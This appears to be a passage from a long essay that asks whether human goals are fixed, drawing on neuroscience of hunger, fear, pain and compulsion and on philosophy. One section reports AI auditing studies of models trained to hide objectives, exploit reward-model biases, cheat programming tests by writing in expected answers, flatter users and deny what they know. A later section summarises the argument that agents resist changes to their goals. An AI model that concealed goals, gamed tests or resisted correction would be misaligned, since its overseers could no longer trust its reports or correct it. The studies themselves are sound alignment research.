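Jonas and Kording admit that a brain isn't a processor and that they used the methods naively. They simulated only the start-up of each game, because the simulation was too slow to play the games. They could have learned more from experiments that made the chip repeat a single operation. Neuroscientists often try to isolate one ability, though Jonas and Kording think almost any task an animal performs uses many abilities at once.

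The aim of a game would have been even harder to find than how the chip works. In *Donkey Kong* the player climbs past an ape to rescue a woman, but the game's rules are in a program stored on a cartridge. No part of the chip is specific to apes or rescue, since the same chip also runs *Space Invaders*. If people learn some of their goals, a nun and a banker may similarly differ in the strengths of billions of synapses rather than in which parts their brains have.

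### Guessing a motive from a scan

Researchers often interpret brain scans by reasoning backwards from brain activity to mental state. For example, if earlier studies found that a region became active when people felt disgust, researchers might conclude that someone is feeling disgust because that region is active. The psychologist Russell Poldrack called this reverse inference. In 2006 he pointed out that its strength depends on how often the region is active when people are not in that mental state.

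Poldrack tested the idea on Broca's area, a region known for its part in language. In a database of brain-imaging results, activity turned up there in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language, or 19 per cent. It also turned up in 199 of 2,353 comparisons that didn't, or about 8.5 per cent. Suppose that before seeing a scan we think it equally likely that the person was or wasn't using language. If Broca's area is active, the probability of language becomes

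0.19 / (0.19 + 0.085) ≈ 0.69.

A rise from 50 to 69 per cent is evidence, but it is much weaker than people might expect from one of the most famous links between a brain region and an ability. The figures also depend on which experiments the database contains.

A 2011 *New York Times* article showed how easily such reasoning goes wrong. Its author reported that the sound and sight of a ringing iPhone activated a brain region called the insula, and concluded that people loved their phones. Poldrack and more than forty other researchers replied that the insula is active in up to a third of all brain-imaging studies, and that many of those studies concern unpleasant things such as pain or disgust.

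Reverse inference is especially tempting in arguments that everyone ultimately wants pleasure. In 2007 the economist William Harbaugh and two colleagues gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them while some of the money went to a food bank. Sometimes the women could choose whether to give, and sometimes the experimenters took the money like a tax. Activity rose in regions linked to reward even when the women had no choice. This result doesn't show whether the women give for the pleasant feeling, as a hedonist may say, or because they want hungry people to eat. Butler's reply about revenge applies here too, since a woman who wants hungry people to eat, for their own sake, should also be pleased when they get food.

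More recent methods do much better by using patterns across the whole brain. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin scanned three people while each listened to 16 hours of stories, and trained a model on the results. When the same people heard a new story, the model could often reconstruct its gist. It worked badly on people it hadn't been trained on, and participants could defeat it by silently counting or naming animals.

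That model learned because the researchers knew which words went with each scan. To train a similar one to recognise super-goals, they would need scans of people whose super-goals they already knew, but the dispute is about whether anyone has super-goals. They could instead use people's accounts of their deepest goals, but the model would then learn to predict those accounts, including their mistakes.

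### Drives that may be readable

Simple drives look easier to read off the brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain to build a computer simulation of more than 125,000 neurons. They gave all the neurons the same simple electrical properties. Whether a neuron excited or inhibited its neighbours depended on the chemical it released, which other researchers had predicted from microscope images.

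The researchers then switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar. Activity spread through the network to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with. Neurons for bitter tastes reduced that response. The simulation also predicted which neurons in between were involved, and the researchers checked this by activating or silencing the corresponding neurons in living flies. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check were right, including some about how flies groom their antennae.

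The wiring diagram predicted a good deal in the fly, although it had often failed in the worm. This may be partly because Shiu and colleagues studied a short, fast route from a particular taste to a particular movement. They could recognise the feeding circuit because they already knew that one end detects sugar and the other moves the mouthparts. A wish to be a good doctor has no such endpoints. The student might pursue it by reading, apologising to a patient or going to bed early, and no single sense organ detects success.

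The model also left out neuropeptides and other changes in the state of the body, so the simulated fly was never hungry. A real fly is less inclined to extend its proboscis for sugar when it has just eaten. The model therefore reproduced a feeding response without much of what makes eating more or less attractive to a fly from hour to hour.

Other researchers are cataloguing the cells that could supply this missing part. In 2025 one team published a map of the human hypothalamus based on more than 400,000 cells. If genes specify most of the wiring in this region, as Byrnes thinks, the cells that make rodents thirsty, for example, should form roughly the same circuit in each animal. Researchers may eventually list most of a mouse's innate drives and find similar cells in people.

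Even this list would be hard to complete. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* points out that most cell types in these deep regions are very rare. A disease could kill 30 per cent of a group of a few thousand neurons by destroying several hundred cells, too few for traditional counting methods to detect. Researchers also don't know how much the size of such a group varies between healthy people. They may not yet be able to tell if one person has twice as many cells for some social drive as another.

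The preprint also includes compassion, social bonding and curiosity among this region's innate drives. If that is correct, reading the brain might reveal more than the drives for food and water. But researchers looking for a top-level goal would still have to find a circuit that ranked above all the others.

### Looking for a goal in a machine

AI researchers can study how to recognise a goal without most of the difficulty of recording one. A language model's developers can read its weights, the numbers that make it up, exactly. They can also stop the model at any point in a calculation, copy it, and run it again. They can even plant a goal in it, so they know the right answer when others try to identify the goal.

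In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to get high scores from the systems that rate its answers, even where those systems had silly biases. The researchers made up the biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded.

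The successful teams had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team had neither and could only question the model. The training data included documents about the invented biases, so a team could find strong clues by searching the text, and the teams' success therefore does not show that looking inside a mind reveals its goals. To run such a search on a person, we would need a searchable record of everything that had ever influenced her.

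*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and most of the models rarely disclosed theirs. Another AI system investigated each model and made ten guesses about its habit. When the investigator could use only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right 35.5 per cent of the time.

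Three tools did much better than conversation, with success rates between 52 and 58 per cent, and none of them used the model's internal activity. They used another AI system to write many different openings for the model to continue, sometimes as plain text and sometimes in the role of the user. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. They raised success from 40 to 47 per cent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but slightly lowered it on those trained most strongly against confessing.

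In one example, access to a model's internal activity wasn't enough. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A tool that breaks the model's activity into components people can label found one for the format of programming contest questions. This was closely related to the cheating, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never worked out what the component meant. With another model, the same tool found components about regulation and criticism of government. The investigator followed that clue and identified the model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using conversation alone.

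Another tool altered the models' activity to make them more honest, but they then often admitted to faults they didn't have. The overall success rate with this tool fell to 22 per cent. A drug or brain implant that made people confess could also produce false confessions.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of models that keep secrets, reached a similar overall result. One model behaved as if it knew the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. Reading the models' internal activity helped an investigator guess the secrets, but the most effective method was to write the first words of a confession and let the model finish it.

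These results don't show that reading goals from the inside is impossible. The investigator in the 2026 study was a fairly weak model for that year, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable ones may make better use of the same tools. But the planted habits were narrow, and the training that produced them may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. Showing that a model had a super-goal would also take much more than finding a hidden habit, because the investigators would have to find out what all its other goals were for.

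### Strong or supreme

Suppose researchers could find goals in a person's brain and measure how strongly each one influences her choices. There is some precedent in a 2006 experiment by Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad, who recorded from neurons just above monkeys' eyes while the monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey treated one drop of the first juice as worth three drops of the second, some neurons fired about equally whichever of those amounts it chose. These neurons seemed to register how much the monkey valued its choice, whatever the flavour.

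A goal can have the largest value in the brain without being supreme. Suppose that staying alive counts for 10 in the student's decisions, helping her sister for 6 and keeping a promise for 5. Staying alive is her strongest goal, but if she has promised to help her sister, the other two goals together outweigh it by 11 to 10. If staying alive were supreme, no combination of other goals could outweigh it. Researchers who measured her brain only when nothing threatened her life might not be able to tell which was true. They would have to know how her brain combines the values, including in situations she has never been in.

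A brain circuit can override all others in controlling a movement without setting a person's top-level goal. Breathing is an example. Most people who hold their breath give in within a minute or two, and if someone held on until they fainted, circuits in the brainstem would start them breathing again. But those circuits control the chest muscles, not everything the person wants. Someone determined to die can still arrange to be unable to breathe, and a rescuer can risk drowning by swimming into a flooded cave.

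Even if every choice depends on some part of the brain, that part need not represent a person's top-level goal. Jonas and Kording found 1,560 transistors in the microprocessor that stopped all three games when removed, but the games don't exist for the sake of those transistors. Similarly, everything a person says or does requires motor neurons, but moving muscles isn't the goal of human life. The same problem applies to the dopamine system, which helps the brain learn from reward and is an obvious candidate because so many kinds of motivation involve it. So even if every choice did depend on circuitry for a named goal, as the fixed super-goals view predicts, that wouldn't be enough to prove the view right.

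### Unchanged or unchangeable

A single record of someone's brain can't show whether a goal is fixed. If researchers scanned a man every year from age twenty to sixty and found the same goal each time, they would know that it hadn't changed, but not whether it could have. He may never have heard a good argument against it or had any reason to want another.

A circuit present at birth may still change later. The preprint on cell types compares puberty's effect on innate drives to updating the variables in business software while leaving the rest of the code unchanged. A researcher who looked only at the wiring might miss a large change in the person's priorities.

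Maps of the roundworm brain show how hard it is to separate what is innate from what isn't. In 2021 researchers published wiring diagrams of eight genetically identical worms of different ages, from newly hatched to adult. The overall shape of the brain stayed much the same as the worms grew, but they gained many new connections, and some connections were present in only some of the worms. One map alone would not have shown which connections were guaranteed by the genes.

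In some machines, we can see from the wiring that nothing inside can rewrite a stored program. An Atari's processor, for example, can read a game cartridge but has no way to write to it, so playing *Donkey Kong* can never change the game's program. If the brain kept a person's top goal in a separate store that other regions could read but not alter, we might be able to establish from anatomy alone that the goal was fixed.

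Nobody has found a separate store for goals in the brain. In most of the brain, the synapses that carry signals also change with use, so the same connections both process and store information. Some innate circuits may change much less than others. But the cortex sends fibres to the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a person's thoughts can influence the circuits behind innate drives.

The presence of a nerve fibre doesn't show what its signals can do. In 2009 Todd Hare and colleagues scanned dieters as they chose between foods. In dieters who often turned down tasty but unhealthy food, activity in a region that registers value reflected both taste and health, while in the others it reflected only taste. A second region, towards the side of the frontal lobes, was more active when dieters resisted temptation, and it seemed to influence the first. Thinking about health may therefore affect how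 much the brain values a biscuit at that moment. But the scans can't show whether the dieter's liking for biscuits has changed or will be as strong as ever tomorrow.

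## Changing the brain and watching what is wanted

Hare's scans could not show whether thinking about health changed how much the dieters liked biscuits, because his team only observed the brain. A common cause such as tiredness might both quieten a brain region and make people give in to temptation, even if the region had no effect on temptation. If researchers switch on a group of neurons at times they choose, and each time the animal starts seeking something it was not seeking before, they can rule out tiredness and most other explanations.

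Experiments that switch neurons on still have to show that the neurons affect a goal and not just a movement. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made patients' hands move by stimulating their brains during surgery, they told him that he had caused the movement and they had not. Stimulating a circuit that carries a goal should have a more flexible effect. If it makes an animal want food, the animal should walk to food on the other side of the cage, press a lever if that is how to get food, and search if there is none.

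In these experiments, researchers keep the world the same and try to change the subject's goal, whereas moving the woman's meal to a café changed the world and kept her goal the same. They may change a final goal or only the strength of a drive or habit. If the subject is a person, we can also ask whether she endorses the change or feels that the new desire isn't really hers. We can also look for anything that stayed the same throughout, since a fixed super-goal would have to be part of it.

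### Hunger on demand

The clearest experiments involve AgRP neurons, a group of cells at the base of the hypothalamus named after a protein they release. They become more active when an animal is short of food. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson, 2010) used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into these neurons in mice, so that blue light shone into the brain would make them fire.

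The mice were well fed, and the researchers tested them in the morning, when mice usually rest. They were eating voraciously within minutes of the light coming on. According to AOCS's *How to control eating behavior* (2011), they ate about twenty times as much in an hour as the control mice, and stopped as soon as the light went off. Aponte and colleagues found that activating only 800 neurons was enough to make mice eat, and that they ate more when the light activated more neurons or flashed faster. The mice needed no training, and the light made them eat rather than drink.

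In *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice* (2011), Krashes, Koda and colleagues switched on the same neurons with a drug that otherwise has little effect. In the first half hour, the mice ate nearly four times as much as controls. The controls had received the same virus and drug, but their neurons couldn't make the receptor the drug acts on, so neither the surgery nor the drug alone could explain the difference.

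The researchers then made the mice work for food. A mouse had to poke its nose into a hole once for the first pellet, four times for the second, seven times for the third, and so on. Well-fed mice with their hunger neurons switched on worked up to about the same number of pokes per pellet as mice that had gone without food for 24 hours. When the researchers took the food away, the mice dug and searched where it was usually kept, and remained restless for hours. With food in the cage, the drug did not make them run about more than usual, so the extra activity seems to have been a search for food.

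In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, mice whose heads were held still responded to the light by licking up more liquid food. The same neurons can therefore make a mouse walk, poke, dig or lick, depending on what might get it food. We would expect this if the neurons affect what the mouse seeks rather than one particular movement.

Mice might eat because they want food, or because hunger is unpleasant and eating ends it. Hungry mice come to prefer a flavour they tasted while researchers silenced their AgRP neurons, which suggests that activity in these neurons feels bad. But the neurons normally fall quiet within seconds of the mouse seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite, so eating only to quiet them doesn't easily explain why mice finish the meal.

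In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues tested this by turning the light off before giving the mice any food. After an hour of light, the mice ate nearly as much as they would after a night without food. Even one minute of light increased what they ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. They also worked for food, pressing a food lever 223 times on average and a dummy lever 28 times. Mice without the light-sensitive protein did not respond this way. Waiting half an hour between turning off the light and providing food weakened the effect only slightly.

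Reviewers of *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* pointed out that an hour of such rapid stimulation might have left the neurons firing after the light went off. If so, the mice could still have been eating to end an unpleasant feeling. Thirst, though a similar drive, seems to work differently. When the same experiment was done on neurons that cause thirst, mice drank a great deal while the light was on, but an hour of light beforehand did not make them drink more later.

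Both explanations of hunger may be partly right. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) found that switching on AgRP neurons increased the dopamine response to food and reduced the response to cocaine, but did not produce a sustained rise in dopamine when there was nothing to eat. They conclude that hunger is unpleasant in itself but also makes eating much more rewarding.

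A temporary change in this drive can also leave a lasting preference. Chen and colleagues gave mice an unfamiliar kind of pellet after an hour of light. On later days, the mice still ate far more of these pellets than they had at first, even without the light and with plenty of ordinary food at home. So a drive can create a taste that persists when the drive is weak, much as praise could create the pianist's love of Schubert.

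### Mice that stop eating

Silencing AgRP neurons makes mice eat less at the time of day when they normally eat most, and destroying the neurons has a much larger effect. *The Ghrelin-AgRP Neuron Nexus in Anorexia Nervosa* describes how Luquet and colleagues used diphtheria toxin to kill only the AgRP neurons in mice, since no other neurons carried a receptor for the toxin. Adult mice then ate far less and lost weight quickly, and according to *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance*, several laboratories agree that the loss of appetite can be fatal. *Regulation of substrate utilization and adiposity by Agrp neurons* reports that the mice survive and even gain weight if they are fed through a stomach tube.

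These mice had food in front of them but didn't eat enough to stay alive. That is odd if everything a mouse does serves a goal of survival, though a mouse probably doesn't know that it will die without food. People do know this, and cancer patients who lose their appetite during chemotherapy often make themselves eat because they want to recover, so eating becomes purely instrumental for them.

Destroying the same neurons in newborn mice has little effect on how much they eat. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* notes that some of the neurons' connections don't form until about a week after birth, so other circuits may have time to take over. So even a basic drive may not depend on one irreplaceable group of cells.

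The mice also keep other motives. *The mitigation of activity-based anorexia by obese adipose tissue transplant is abolished* reports that mice that lose their AgRP neurons soon after birth respond more strongly to cocaine as adults. The falsifiable form of the fixed super-goals view predicts that disabling the circuitry for the top goal will remove the motive for everything else. AgRP neurons do affect more than eating, but a drive can influence many kinds of behaviour without being the purpose of all of them. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* reports that activity in these neurons makes mice less anxious and more willing to take risks, and Byrnes adds that hunger reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain.

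### Gambling as a side effect

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that produce dopamine, which makes movement slow and stiff. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, including people who had shown little interest in these things before.

*Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German medical guideline, cites a survey of more than 3,000 patients in which 14 per cent had at least one impulse control disorder, and a third of those had several. About 17 per cent of patients taking an agonist were affected, compared with 7 per cent of the others. In a French study that followed patients for five years, nearly half of those taking agonists developed a disorder. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*,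 a European survey, found that about 45 per cent of all patients reported some such behaviour, but it counted excessive hobbies and overuse of medication. Only 4.2 per cent reported compulsive gambling.

These surveys didn't assign patients to drugs at random, so people who take agonists may have differed from the others already. They tend to be younger, for example. But other evidence makes it likely that the drugs are largely responsible. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic described 11 patients who had become compulsive gamblers, seven of them within three months of first taking an agonist or increasing the dose. Newly diagnosed patients who haven't yet taken any drugs for the disease seem no more prone to these compulsions than healthy people. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, point out that some patients who take the same drugs for restless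 legs also develop compulsions.

The drug probably makes many tempting things harder to resist, since different patients acquire different compulsions from it and some acquire several. It would therefore be too simple to say that it gives a retired teacher the final goal of gambling. Which temptation takes hold may depend on the person's history and what is available. The teacher may also care about his wife as much as ever, and hide his losses from her for that reason. *Trait Impulsivity and Anhedonia* lists lying and stealing among the behaviours that these urges lead to.

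Patients don't clearly endorse the urges or reject them. *Nonmotor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease in 2012* describes compulsive shoppers whose impulses feel irresistible, intrusive or senseless. But *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* lists pleasure during the act as a core feature of these disorders, so a patient may enjoy an evening at the slot machines and still wish he didn't want to go. The usual treatment is to reduce the dose, although *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* warns that this often makes movement worse. A patient who accepts more stiffness to be rid of an urge is acting on something he cares about more, which the drug evidently left intact.

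Wanting something more doesn't always mean enjoying it more. Cindy Wyvell and Kent Berridge raised dopamine in a part of the rat brain called the nucleus accumbens, and the rats worked harder for sugar whenever they noticed a signal associated with it. But when they tasted sugar, their faces showed no more pleasure than before. If people are similar, a drug can make someone pursue a thing more without making it more enjoyable. A hedonist can say that the patients above still want only pleasure and that the drug has changed what they find pleasant. However, a stronger desire without greater enjoyment is hard for hedonism to explain unless the person mistakenly expects more enjoyment.

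From the 1980s, the neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage deep in both sides of the brain who might sit for hours doing nothing, without feeling bored. They seemed to have lost the motive for almost everything, but could often do a task well when someone asked them to. The fixed super-goals view seems to predict such a loss of motive if someone loses the one goal that all the others serve, but these patients may instead have lost the machinery that starts actions, which every goal depends on.

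### A sudden taste for Johnny Cash

In deep-brain stimulation, surgeons implant thin electrodes that deliver a steady electric current to a chosen part of the brain. Doctors can adjust the current or switch it off, so they can compare the same person with and without it.

In 2014 Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys described a Dutch patient of about 60, whom they called Mr B. Surgeons had placed electrodes near his nucleus accumbens to treat the severe obsessive-compulsive disorder he had suffered from for decades. He had never been a great music lover, though he liked the Rolling Stones and the Beatles. Some months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought Cash's recordings and for a long time listened to nothing else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites, and his passion for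 Cash returned only when the stimulation resumed.

Mr B. apparently listened to Cash for the sake of the music, so his passion looks like a new final goal, though a small one. He also welcomed it. But he is only one patient, and he knew about the stimulator. The treatment had also relieved his illness, so the passion could have come from being happier and more confident. A better test would switch the current on and off without his knowing when, and record what he chose to play. Even if the current was responsible, it did not create the desire on its own, since he had to hear the song first.

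Some people lose interests after such operations. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients before and after surgery. Several said they no longer felt like themselves, and one complained of having lost all passion. But doctors usually reduce dopamine drugs after the operation, so the electrodes may not have been the cause. Suddenly moving well after years of serious illness could also have changed how patients felt.

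It can be hard to know which state of mind to consult when asking whether a person endorses a change. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator let him move but made him manic. With the current off, he was clear-headed but bedridden. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, when they considered him competent to decide. He chose to have it on, although this meant living in a psychiatric hospital. His endorsement carries some weight because he gave it when he wasn't manic, whereas an answer given only with the current on might have been a symptom of the mania.

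### A woman who didn't fear snakes

S.M. is an American woman with Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that has destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. The amygdala is a small structure involved in recognising and responding to danger. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported taking her to a shop that sold snakes and spiders. She had told them she hated both, but she held a snake and repeatedly asked to touch more dangerous ones, saying she was curious. Frightening films and a haunted house did not scare her either.

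Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues later had S.M. and two other people with damage to both amygdalae breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide (*Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, 2013). Breathing a lot of carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic and causes a feeling of suffocation. All three had panic attacks. They gasped, tried to pull off their masks and described sensations that were completely new to them, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013). Science Friday's *What Scared the Fearless Woman?* calls it the first scare of S.M.'s adult life.

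A press release by John Riehl gives the comparison with healthy people, of whom only 3 out of 12 panicked. Suppose that the patients were no more likely to panic than anyone else, and that 6 of the 15 people were going to panic. The chance that all three patients would be among those 6 is

(6 × 5 × 4) / (15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 per cent. So people without a working amygdala may panic more easily, although with three patients we can't be sure.

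A single circuit for staying alive does not easily explain why S.M. panicked at the gas but did not keep away from the snakes. The better explanation is that people have separate mechanisms for different dangers, and that her mechanism for threats outside the body is damaged while the one for suffocation still works. S.M. could see the snakes, and the staff had told her which ones were dangerous. This counts against the objection that her goal of staying alive is intact and that the amygdala only helped to detect threats. Her behaviour fits better with several innate drives that usually promote survival than with a single goal of staying alive.

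We can't ask S.M. whether she endorses the change in quite the way we could ask Mr B., because the disease probably damaged her amygdala when she was young. She may remember being frightened as a child, but she has no adult life with ordinary fear for comparison. She also did not choose the loss, and no one can reverse it to see what she would prefer.

### Pain that people don't mind

Some people with brain damage can feel pain without being bothered by it, even though the dislike of pain seems harder to remove than any other. This condition is called pain asymbolia. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients, whose damage mostly involved the insula. The patients could tell sharp from dull and recognised that a stimulus was painful, but they didn't grimace or pull away as other people would, and some smiled.

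Morphine can have a milder version of this effect, and so could some brain operations that surgeons once performed for severe pain. Patients often reported that the pain was still there but no longer troubled them. But many of those operations also made patients apathetic, so they may have cared less about everything.

Researchers can run a more precise test in mice. In 2019 Gregory Corder and colleagues identified and silenced neurons in the amygdala that responded to painful stimuli. The mice still jerked their paws away from a painful touch, but they spent less time attending to the injured paw and did less to escape or avoid the pain. The reflex still worked, but the motive to avoid pain had weakened. This is nearly the reverse of Penfield's result, in which the hand moved without the patient wanting it to.

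Bentham could reconcile asymbolia with his view by saying that the "sovereign master" he called pain is suffering, and that a sensation isn't suffering if it doesn't bother the person feeling it. This reply is fair because it rests on what makes pain bad, not on a definition invented to avoid the counterexample. But it gives up the idea that everyone is built to avoid the sensation itself. It also implies that the aversion depends on particular brain circuits, which damage can disable.

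The philosopher Colin Klein has suggested that people with asymbolia no longer care about their bodies in the ordinary way. Some don't react to threatening gestures either, which supports his view. If he is right, they have lost something closer to a final goal than a dislike of one sensation would be. But they continue to eat, talk and cooperate with their doctors, so concern for the body can't have been the only thing that motivated them. They didn't choose the change, unlike a cancer patient who asks for morphine because she wants to enjoy her daughter's visit.

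### Paying to want less

Millions of people now take drugs that weaken hunger. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Tirzepatide acts on the receptors for GLP-1 and for another gut hormone, GIP. In *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake*, McMorrow, Cohen and colleagues (2025) gave mice fast-acting drugs that target the GLP-1 and GIP receptors, and found that the mice's hunger neurons became less active. The combination had a stronger effect than either drug alone. When the researchers switched the neurons back on with light, the mice recovered part of their appetite. The drugs therefore probably work partly by quieting these neurons, although the light may have increased eating by a separate route.

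In a randomised trial published in 2025, Corby Martin and colleagues gave tirzepatide or a placebo to adults with overweight or obesity. After three weeks, the participants ate as much as they liked at a lunch. Those on tirzepatide had cut their intake by about 525 kilocalories more than the placebo group. They also reported less hunger and fewer cravings. Many people who take such drugs say the "food noise" has stopped, meaning they no longer think about food all day.

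The drugs may also reduce the desire for alcohol. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 48 adults with alcohol use disorder, none of whom was seeking treatment, to nine weeks of low-dose semaglutide or a placebo. Those on semaglutide reported a larger fall in craving and drank less when offered their favourite drinks in the laboratory. In daily life they had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but the drug did not significantly reduce the number of drinking days. Perhaps they still wanted to join their friends for a drink but wanted fewer drinks once there. The trial was small, and people can often guess from nausea or weight loss that they are on the real drug, which might affect how much craving they report.

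For most people, the drug seems to weaken a drive without replacing their final goals. A woman who loved cooking for her family may go on cooking for them but eat less herself. If she stops enjoying food altogether, though, she may lose something she valued for its own sake, and some patients do miss that enjoyment.

The drive also tends to return. In January 2026 the *BMJ* published a review of 37 studies of people who stopped taking weight-loss drugs. They regained about 0.4 kilograms a month on average, and the reviewers projected that they would return to their original weight in less than two years. The reverse happened to the mice in Krashes's experiment, which gained 4.6 grams during five days of artificial hunger, then ate less than usual and lost all of it within five days of the last dose. Something in the body seems to keep restoring appetite, and a temporary change in the drive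 need not alter that.

### Causes and reasons

Hunger, fear of outside threats and the dislike of pain are among the best candidates for innate drives, and researchers, drugs or diseases have changed all of them. If any of these drives is a super-goal, the claim that nothing can change a super-goal is false. Someone who says the super-goal is survival or status can correctly answer that nobody has yet found a circuit for either, so nobody has tried to switch it off. But this also means that none of these experiments has detected such a goal.

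None of this evidence refutes the weaker claim that no argument can change a super-goal. Reasoning did not change the mice's desire for food or S.M.'s fear of snakes, and the man who took up gambling may have had excellent reasons not to. Outside intervention caused all of these changes, so we learn little from them about what reasons could have done.

A woman who decides to take semaglutide combines reflection with outside intervention. She has thought about her appetite and decided that she would be better off with less of it. Someone who believes in fixed super-goals can say that she is weakening a drive that threatens her deeper goal of survival. This may be true if her doctor has warned her about her heart, but it is less convincing if she wants to lose weight for a film role and accepts some danger to her health. Deutsch's supporters can point out that she criticised an inborn desire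 and got rid of much of it, but she needed the injection because criticism alone was not enough.

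## Can people revise their deepest goals by their own efforts?

Many philosophers doubt that thinking alone, without a drug or other outside help, could change what a person ultimately wants. If they are right, people can reason about how to reach their deepest goals but not about whether to have them.

### The doctor who doesn't ask whether to heal

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor a statesman about whether to produce law and order. They take the end for granted and look for means, working backwards, like someone planning a geometrical construction, until they reach a step they can take at once. If they find that a step is impossible, for example because it needs money they cannot get, they give up the search.

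This is a good description of a doctor at a patient's bedside. But on holiday she may ask herself whether to go on being a doctor, and then healing is one of the things she is deliberating about. Aristotle may have meant only that each deliberation takes some end for granted, and that end can differ from one deliberation to the next. He also thought that a wise person deliberates well about the good life in general, which is hard to do without asking how much honour or friendship matters. Someone could answer that the wise person still takes living well for granted. The philosopher Kleinig calls it contestable whether all of a person's ends fall under anything so broad.

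In New Advent's *Question 82. The will*, a translation from the *Summa Theologiae*, the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas argues that the will cannot help wanting happiness, just as the intellect cannot help accepting the first principles of reasoning. He thinks people remain free to want or not want anything they could be happy without. He quotes Augustine's remark that everyone desires happiness, and adds that if this desire were not necessary, at least a few people would lack it.

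A want that everyone has might still be one that people could lose, so the lack of exceptions is weak evidence. The claim that everyone wants happiness also depends on what happiness means. *Aquinas on Human Happiness and the Natural Desire for God* says Aquinas meant the good that would leave a person with nothing further to desire. In that sense, a miser who seeks fulfillment in gold and a nun who seeks it in God both want happiness. The claim then rules out very little, because anyone who wants anything would like their wants to be satisfied. It would rule out more if happiness meant a pleasant feeling, but then people who knowingly accept a more painful life might be exceptions. Aquinas's version allows the miser to give up gold and seek happiness in God instead, and that much freedom would satisfy most critics of fixed super-goals.

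### Judging a new goal by the old one

Writers on AI make a more general argument. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a machine that loves books, and an arsonist who offers to make it enjoy burning them. The machine should refuse, because its future self would destroy the books it now wants to protect. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with almost any final goal have a reason to protect it, since they are more likely to achieve it if they still have it later. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who rejects this reasoning, calls it the finality argument. Häggström relied on it in his reply to Müller and Cannon.

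Bostrom allows several exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it, or drop a goal that takes a lot of memory to store and hardly ever matters. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. His human example is a person who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. He also thinks people often seem happy to let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what their goals are.

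People do sometimes protect their goals. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to start craving them. He also imagines a man halfway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who turns down a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. But Byrnes treats the finality argument (that people will protect their current goals) as a strong default rather than a law, because people are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades and think they have become wiser. People looking back may approve of their new desires only because they now judge by those desires, so researchers would need to record people's reasons before their goals change.

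The argument also assumes that we can tell when a goal has stayed the same. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) discusses Hortense, a character Sharon Street adapted from an example of Derek Parfit's. Hortense cares about pain as most people do, except that she doesn't care about pain on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, knowing that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel. She might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. We could say that Hortense has one odd goal that never changes, or that her goals change twice a week. Petersen prefers the second, because Hortense has to plot against herself.

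Totschnig objects that a goal depends on how its owner understands the world. If someone asked us to remove all the phlogiston from a house, we would not know what to do, because phlogiston, which chemists once believed was released by burning, does not exist. Similarly, a nun who wants above all to serve God may conclude that there is no God. She can then no longer pursue her goal as she used to, though she has not decided that it is a bad one. She might keep caring for the sick, but for their sake instead of God's. A defender of the finality argument can reply that she cared about them all along. This may be true, but it needs evidence from before she lost her faith, such as whether she was upset when patients suffered in ways she believed were good for their souls.

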